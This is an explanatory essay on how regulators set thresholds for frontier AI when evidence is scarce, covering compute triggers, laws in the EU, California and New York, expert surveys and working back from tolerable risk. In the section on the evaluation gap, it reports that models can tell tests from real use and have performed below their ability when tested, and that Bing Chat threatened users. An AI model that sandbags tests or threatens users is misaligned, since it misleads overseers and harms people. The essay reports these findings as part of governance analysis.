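# Setting regulatory thresholds for AI when evidence is scarce and decisions are irreversible

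## What a regulatory threshold does and why evidence for it is scarce

A regulatory threshold is a stated line that, when crossed, triggers a legal duty or changes what the law allows. Speed limits are thresholds, and so is the income at which a higher rate of tax begins. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, thresholds mostly determine which developers must test their models, report on them or withhold them from release. Regulators have to set these thresholds before the worst harms they want to prevent have happened often enough to measure.

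Suppose a regulator must decide today which new models need safety testing before release. She worries that a model could give a person with little training enough help to make a biological weapon. In this example, nobody has yet made one this way, so she has no casualty figures, accident reports or failure rate per thousand models. She still has to write the rule because the models are coming out this year. Developers have already faced a version of this problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

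### The parts of a threshold

A regulatory threshold has three parts: a quantity that somebody can measure, a trigger level, and a duty for those above that level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold in much this way. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state AI safety bill. Its examples from outside AI include thresholds with different consequences. An American bank with $250 billion or more in total assets comes under heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A children's product can't be sold if any part a child can reach contains more than 100 parts per million of lead.

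The parts of a threshold also constrain one another. Most AI thresholds so far use training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model. The European Union, for instance, has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists, and nobody can count the people a model affects until after its release. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a law can hardly demand care over training data from a developer who learns only after release that the law applies.

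Compute is a proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "a very imperfect proxy", though an easy one to measure. The paper recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and advises against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The less accurately a proxy tracks risk, the lighter the duties a regulator can reasonably attach to it.

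### False alarms and misses

Any proxy sorts some models wrongly, producing false alarms (safe models above the threshold) and misses (dangerous models below it). Lowering the threshold tends to reduce misses but add false alarms. Suppose ten models come out in a year and three are dangerous: the largest, third largest and seventh largest by training compute. The regulator doesn't know which three. If she requires testing for only the two largest, she gets one false alarm and two misses. If she extends the requirement to the top four, she gets two false alarms and one miss. Extending it to the top seven leaves no misses, but the developers of four safe models pay for tests that find nothing.

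No position of the line removes both errors, because the ten models rank differently by size than by danger. Moving the line only swaps one error for the other. If she could rank the models by danger, a line just below the third most dangerous would make no mistakes. Even then, models that barely differ could face very different duties, because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks rise by degrees while a threshold divides models into two groups.

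In practice, the choice is often about where to set the threshold relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes levels above, at and below it. The lowest placement is the most cautious but may burden developers needlessly, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A threshold above the frontier exempts every current model, including any that is already dangerous. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one dangerous model depends on the harm each error does, which depends on the duty the threshold triggers. A false alarm is a nuisance if the duty is to fill in a form, but if it is a ban, a false alarm keeps a useful product from everyone.

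### Prior, baseline, calibration, irreversibility

To choose among these lines, the regulator also needs some idea of how likely the danger is. A *prior* is the probability she assigns before considering the evidence at hand. In a bad flu season, for example, a doctor thinks a patient is fairly likely to have flu even before the swab comes back, because half the waiting room has it. A *baseline* is the forecast the regulator starts from and must give reasons to depart from. If a builder's last ten kitchens took about six weeks each, six weeks is the baseline for the next one, and the builder should explain why if he promises three.

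*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Forecasters can check their calibration because they make many forecasts, but an AI regulator makes too few to do the same.

An outcome is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it without unacceptable harm or expense. The release of an open-weight AI model is a clear example. Its developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model for anyone to copy, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall them after release. Lost benefits can also be irreversible. If a needless rule delays a drug and a patient dies waiting for it, repealing the rule later cannot undo the death.

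### Why the data are scarce

AI regulators have nothing like the evidence that car insurers use to price the risk of accidents. Insurers can observe millions of drivers and crashes every day, in cars that change slowly.

A regulator has few developers to learn from. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. In 2025 only twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, the document in which a developer of frontier models sets out how it plans to manage their risks. The cost also keeps independent scientists from repeating a training run to check what a developer reports about it.

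Models also change quickly. In the year before the February 2026 report, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. Major laws take years to draft and pass. A careful record of how models behaved two years ago would describe systems few people still use, and their successors may not fail in the same ways.

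Evidence is also scarce because the events that matter most are rare. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch in 1986 after nine successful missions. The good record was one reason engineers neglected the safety warnings, and it should have reassured them less than it did. Suppose, for illustration, that each launch carried an independent one-in-ten chance of disaster. Nine successes in a row would still happen about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A regulator who wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe far below one in ten learns even less from a few years without one.

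A regulator mostly cannot use test scores to predict how much harm a model will cause, so tests do little to make up for the lack of accidents to learn from. A test of virology knowledge measures what a model can answer, but an outbreak would also require a person with the intent, a laboratory, the materials and a fair amount of luck. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. In one experiment they describe, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they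 have performed below their ability when tested. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the test failed to draw out its ability.

Companies hold much of the evidence that exists. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of the technical and organisational choices behind it. In the United States, companies can formally tell regulators what they know through public comments, which federal agencies must invite on most proposed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and used a language model to extract the sources they cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less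 evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. This is some evidence against the fear that industry swamps agencies with technical papers, at least through public comments. But counting citations cannot detect internal test results that companies chose to leave out.

### How much evidence a rule needs

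Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's position the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they risk adopting measures that are ineffective or harmful, and such measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they can leave society exposed. This is the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, applied to whole rules instead of single models. Bengio and colleagues had no mandate to recommend policies, so they describe the dilemma without proposing a way to resolve it.

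One response is to ask for strong evidence before acting. When California debated the bill that Newsom later vetoed, several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that regulators should leave the existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI, that is, the risk it adds beyond that of older computer systems. A 2024 article by seventeen researchers, Bommasani among them, took a more conditional line: if a policy commits the government heavily, the risks behind it should meet a high evidentiary standard. (All three statements appear in Casper and colleagues, who gathered them in order to argue with them, and short quotations picked by an opponent may not show a position at its best.)

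In the California study, Bommasani and colleagues argue that duties should be proportionate to risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and the burden does not stifle innovation. Policymakers should also look at marginal risk, they argue, since a danger that search engines already pose is a poor reason for a special rule about AI. Experts interpret the partial evidence on the gravest risks very differently, with some putting those risks decades away and others thinking societal-scale harm could arise within months. Bommasani and colleagues do not require harm to occur before policymakers act, because they count simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies as evidence. They observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage.

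Casper and colleagues reply that the gaps in the evidence are systematic. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what they can measure, and unprecedented harms have left no data. Much of the field also works for, or takes money from, the firms that a rule would bind. Requiring strong evidence under these conditions will consistently miss the risks that are hard to see. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

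Their proposal distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, much as a regulator might require nutrition labels. They grant that limited knowledge can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because the process rule produces the missing knowledge. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. If a compute threshold for registration covers a company it shouldn't, that company does unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible.

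That seems right for registration but not for the whole list, since an independent risk assessment takes much more work than filling in a form. Government has costs too. The California study cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years, though the expected benefits are far larger. Rules that produce information still cost little compared with bans, which justifies a lower standard of proof for them, but they should have to meet some standard.

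Bommasani and colleagues also want incident reporting, disclosure and whistleblower protection, for much the same reason, so the two camps are closer on these rules than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, but it is too early to know how useful they will be.

The current disagreement is about rules that restrict a product while evidence is still coming in. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which covers how assessors should check claims about an AI system, sensibly proposes not using the same standard of evidence for every claim. The evidence required should depend on the claim, how severe an error would be, who would suffer it, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. A regulator could apply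 the same test to her own rules, and would then require less evidence to delay the release of open weights, which nobody can take back, than to permanently ban a product that is already helping people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object that the exercise still needs a probability. They write of the risk from AI that matches the full range of human abilities, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and conclude that estimates of this risk are not meaningful. This is a fair warning against false precision. But the regulator accepts some chance of a miss whatever trigger level she picks, and also if she sets no threshold, whether or not she writes the number down.

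## The triggers now in AI law and how their numbers were chosen

Most laws on advanced AI models use training compute to define which models or developers they cover. The European Union set its trigger at 10^25 FLOP, and American lawmakers have repeatedly chosen 10^26. Neither has published much about how it chose its number. The table shows the main triggers as of October 2026, along with a US federal order that no longer applies.

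| Law | Quantity and trigger level | Main duties above the line | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties apply from August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government, including on safety tests | Issued October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |
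| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; above the revenue line, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |

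Illinois' SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

### How the triggers work

A company can contest the European trigger. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. To rebut this, the company has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

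The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the size of the training data, the results of capability tests and, as Bommasani and colleagues note, whether the model reaches at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission therefore has separate procedures for correcting false alarms and misses, and each handles one model at a time.

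A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out that companies can usually tell before training ends that they will pass it, because they allocate computing resources long in advance. A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

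The trigger level has not changed since the Act became law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed or simplified many of the Act's other duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the text as it stood that day, still lists the trigger level as 10^25 and shows no amendment to the article.

In the United States, President Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10^26, which was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary had 90 days to do so (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

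California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further on new material) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether a threshold should rest on cost and computation or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, so an error in its compute threshold matters less than it would have under SB 1047.

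### Estimating a training run

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the developer counts only those.

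For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Meta has published figures like these for two of its Llama models. The smaller model would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

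The formula covers only the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, the passage of the AI Act that explains the threshold, also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12), or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That raises the smaller model's total from well below the 10^25 threshold to just above it.

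Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated the cost of training runs at both thresholds on Nvidia's H100 chip. He assumed that a chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the estimate to about $10 million, or $104 million for 10^26. The Commission's figure for 10^25 is higher, at "tens of millions of Euros". Clark's favourable assumptions of low-precision arithmetic and a bulk discount may explain some of the gap.

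### Where the numbers came from

The AI Act gives reasons for using compute but none for choosing 10^25. According to the recital, training compute was one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities when the Act took effect, so lawmakers should set an "initial threshold" and adjust it as technology changes. The impact assessment for the Commission's first proposal in April 2021 doesn't explain the number either, because that proposal had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one in 2023.

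The European Commission's questions and answers come closest to an official explanation. They say that the threshold exists to "capture the most advanced models", and that the Commission may raise it or add others so that it keeps doing so. This explains why the threshold is roughly at the level of the largest models of the time, but not why it is 10^25 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25. The same document mentions that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, was working on how to classify these models when the number was already law.

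The Commission's lower threshold has a clearer origin. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) reports that guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and training it took more than 10^23 FLOP. Such models are subject to the Act's basic documentation and copyright duties. Another recital names a billion parameters and a large amount of data as signs of a general-purpose model. By the formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, so the threshold fits that description. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

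Biden's order contains no explanation of 10^26 either. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of December 2024, fourteen months after the order, but no known model above 10^26. The American threshold therefore began above all known models, where it would give warning of future ones without burdening anyone yet, while the European threshold of 10^25 applied to models already on sale.

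Later American laws kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for better training methods, but developers would have had to predict benchmark scores to know whether the law applied. The final bill dropped the idea. SB 53 uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 and gives no reason. In New York, the legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that tested spending on compute, and later amendments replaced that test with California's revenue test. The simplest explanation for the repeated use of 10^26 is that each set of drafters borrowed it from the last. A common number does at least spare companies from tracking several thresholds.

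Drafters can publish their reasons for choosing a threshold, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did for a model treaty. MIRI is a research group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and its treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European level. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites, among other reasons, the strong capabilities of existing models and the algorithmic progress likely before any treaty took effect. Readers who reject the treaty can still see which assumption to dispute, but much less reasoning is available for the European threshold of 10^25.

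Without published reasons, outsiders had to guess how many companies each law would reach. Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a single training run. He co-founded Anthropic, which such laws cover, so he has an interest in the matter. Later reporting supports him on the number of models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Several of those models may belong to the same company, so the number of companies could still be modest.

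### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and training compute. The link is statistical, but strong enough that the most capable models have generally been among those trained with the most compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, adds that compute is also practical, because it is known early, it is a single number, and outsiders can in principle check it.

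Large training runs are also hard to hide. On Clark's assumptions, finishing a 10^26 run in three months takes about 16,000 H100 chips running day and night. The owner of the data centre will know that a customer has rented them, even if it does not know what for. A 10^25 run needs about 1,600 chips for the same period, which is easier to overlook.

Someone still has to check whether a model crosses a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an outside laboratory could repeat a test of a model's capabilities, whereas checking its training compute may require access to the developer's computing records. They also mention an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide whether it applied to them, and many concluded that it didn't.

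### Ways under the line

Better algorithms are the most general problem, because they weaken the link between compute and capability even when nobody is trying to evade the law. Suppose improved methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 10^25 threshold would not cover the new model.

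The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. 10^25 is now too low for picking out the most advanced models, which is its purpose in the Act, but a lawmaker worried about one particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, might find it too high.

Developers can also reach a given capability with less training compute by reusing earlier models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten, so a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might need only 5 × 10^24. They advise regulators to allow for this saving when counting a model's compute. The Commission's guidelines partly do this for the Act's basic duties.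 According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did.

Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. A model can often give better answers if it works longer on each question, and neither Biden's order nor the AI Act counts that work. Pistillo and Villalobos find that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer typically makes up for about 100 times less training. In other words, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26, at a price. A company that answers millions of questions a day would pay that price millions of times, which limits this as a way round the law. Somebody who needs only a few very good answers would hardly notice it. (The estimates come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes, so the factors are rough.)

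A developer might also split one training run into two and call the results separate models. Suppose it trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then continues training for another 8 × 10^24 under a new name. Each run is below the European threshold, but the Act counts cumulative compute, which comes to 1.6 × 10^25 and is above it. The Commission also states that different stages of a model's development are not different models. Biden's order was less clear about whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and other later changes in its total, so this gap seems to have narrowed, though regulators still need to know that the runs took place.

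### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that many techniques greatly improve a model without increasing its training compute. She also criticises governments for adopting trigger levels without evidence to justify them, a criticism the legislative record supports.

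Heim and Koessler accept most of the technical criticism and defend compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. This answers part of Hooker's case, because the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter loses only some time and money if the model passes its tests.

But the defence works better for false alarms than for misses, because a model that the filter misses never gets the closer look that could correct the mistake. A first filter therefore needs either a low threshold or another way to select models for review. In the EU, the Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. California's law has no such power, so its regulators depend more heavily on 10^26 being about right.

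The Commission seems to have reservations about compute as a metric. When it consulted on its guidelines, it asked whether compute was the best metric for generality and capability "despite its various shortcomings". FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, answered no in its *GPAI Consultation* and proposed weighing several criteria together, as the Commission does when it designates a model under the Act. That would probably classify models more accurately, but a company couldn't predict the result before it started training.

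### What experts told the Oxford survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of a broad group of specialists on these questions. Researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which published the survey, ran it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, about 70% of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

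Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a developer has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving threshold-setting to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, to governments alone (−0.42).

Respondents' answers varied most on whether some thresholds should use training compute, and the average was a lukewarm 0.28. Thresholds based on capabilities scored 1.13 and those based on risk 1.07. Respondents were more consistent about what compute should be used for. They agreed that it should not be used alone to judge a risk unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using it to find systems that need further scrutiny (0.68). This is close to Heim and Koessler's position, but it isn't entirely independent support, since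 the survey's designers drew on two draft papers on thresholds that Koessler had co-written.

Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against the first filter (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). This may be partly because companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, but they also know best how easily a developer can reduce training compute. The averages can't separate the two explanations. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so that group's average is based on few people.

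The survey is weaker evidence on whether governments should use thresholds at all, because Schuett and colleagues never asked that directly and acknowledge that the design may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. It also helps little in choosing a number. Respondents wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42) but had no strong view on whether scaling laws should inform a compute threshold (0.31). They disagreed with having only one compute threshold (−0.53) but barely favoured having two or more (0.24).

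### Choosing among other quantities

The California study by Bommasani and colleagues gives more practical advice, which is to start from the purpose of the rule. It sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (including compute), the model's performance in tests, or its impact once people use it. If lawmakers want to protect start-ups, the size of the business is a sensible measure. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test for that ability, and if they fear large-scale disruption, they should count users. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

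The measures most closely tied to harm are the hardest to use. Tests of dangerous abilities suit the purpose well, but regulators have yet to agree on which tests to trust. Some developers have adopted their own capability thresholds, which Bommasani and colleagues see as a possible route to a common standard. Counting users is difficult for an open-weight model because its developer may not know who is running it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law should not rely on compute alone, and that regulators need the power to change both the metric and the number set for it.

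They are most sceptical of general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all fairly small by headcount at the time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer can build a very influential model. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

California's revenue test avoids the second problem, because a supermarket chain with billions in sales has no duties under SB 53 unless it also trains a model above 10^26. The first problem remains. Clark estimates that a 10^26 run costs about $104 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it has sold anything. Such a company would have to report on its model and disclose critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The revenue test spares young companies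 paperwork, but it also places the fewest duties on a developer that may have little experience of managing a dangerous model.

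## Working back from tolerable risk to a measurable trigger

Training compute, revenue and user numbers are all proxies for the risk that a model does serious harm. A regulator can also work backwards from that risk. She decides how much of it is tolerable, models how an AI system could cause the harm, and finds the capability level at which the modelled risk exceeds her limit. Then she picks a test score that indicates this capability and sets the trigger somewhat lower, to leave room for error.

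Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The harm is a cyberattack on a power company that does more than $1 billion of damage, and the regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of such an attack. She estimates that criminal groups make 20 serious attempts a year without the model's help. One attempt in ten gets into the company's network. In a quarter of those cases the group builds malicious software (malware) that works there, and one time in fifty the malware goes on to do damage on that scale. Multiplying these gives

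20 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.01 attacks a year,

or about a 1% chance each year. Suppose AI helps only with the malware. The yearly chance then reaches 2%, which is her limit, when the success rate for malware rises from 25% to 50%.

She asks specialists which models could raise it that far, and they think a model would need to solve 60% of the problems in a certain hacking test. But the test may understate a model's ability by 5 points, and further training or better tools could add another 10 before the next test. She therefore sets the trigger at 45%, and a developer whose model scores higher must add safeguards before releasing it.

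### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The regulator's limit of one percentage point is a *risk threshold*, a trigger defined by the probability and severity of harm. Her score of 45% is a *capability threshold*, defined by what a model can do in tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that companies set risk thresholds on principle, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Regulators should explore the same approach, because they have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk society accepts.

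Risk is a better principle for setting thresholds than capability because it is what the public cares about. It can also be expressed in common units, such as deaths or dollars, so a regulator can hold hacking and biological weapons to the same standard. Capability thresholds for the two might allow very different amounts of danger without anyone noticing. And a company that states its risk limit in advance will find it harder to decide after a worrying result that the risk was acceptable all along.

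Risk is much harder to estimate than capability, because there is little data from past incidents and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Even when an estimate suggests that a capability threshold allows too much risk, a company could keep the threshold, provided it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

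That leaves developers a lot of discretion. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce whatever estimate it wanted. They suggest that regulators could check the estimates themselves, or require the company to divide the work among separate assessors so that no single assessor controls the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

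In 2024, when the paper came out, developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model, or society may strengthen its defences in time. It also means nobody can say how much a given safeguard reduces the risk. In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before any analysis. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often don't match such established frameworks.

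### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries state their limits as numbers. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

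No manufacturer can fly a new design for a billion hours before selling it. Engineers instead estimate how often it will fail from the failure rates of its parts, which they can test. Suppose an aircraft has two independent control systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation works because parts of the same type fail at fairly steady rates, and because engineers can keep the backup mostly separate from the main system. Daily flights later show whether the estimate was badly wrong. When maritime regulators needed a figure for how much benefit justifies a risk of death, they derived it from aviation, partly because aviation has "good statistical data".

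Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI, since severe accidents are rare and American regulators rely partly on expert judgement to estimate their risk. But a reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, so its operators build up a record of which pumps and valves fail. AI developers replace their models within months, which leaves little time to build a similar record. Misuse also involves an opponent who looks for weaknesses in the safeguards, so engineers can't treat two safeguards as independent the way they treat two control systems. Public records of attacks are also poor, because criminals rarely describe the ones that failed and companies often don't disclose the ones that succeeded.

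Regulators in other industries disagree about what level of risk is tolerable, even though they have good data. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the likelihood they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits. An AI regulator looking for a limit to borrow could therefore find support for almost any level.

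She would also have to say which hazards the number covers and over what period. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. When the regulator merged them into a single limit, it chose 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. An AI limit that counted only harm within twelve months of a model's release would exclude harm from a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

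### From a test score to a probability

In the invented example, experts told the regulator which test score corresponded to a 50% success rate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to get such an answer from real experts. Their scenario was a criminal group that tricks its way into a large American company with a targeted email, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the malware step. Professional forecasters had already put the group's chance of success at this step, without AI, at 25%.

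The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each with the fastest human team's solving time. Murray and colleagues chose five, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each of the five, the experts estimated the group's chance of building working malware with its AI model's help, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the model could reliably solve.

The researchers invited twenty experts to a two-hour online workshop. Seven answered all the questions, and the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread what they were estimating. The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Some of them said afterwards that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had led them to raise their estimate each time, so part of the increase may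 come from the format.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached quite different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the final estimates in Group A were between 55% and 60%, while both in Group B were 33%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such a puzzle. Group B thought puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about malware development, which requires solving many problems together. It also thought few criminals know how to use a model well.

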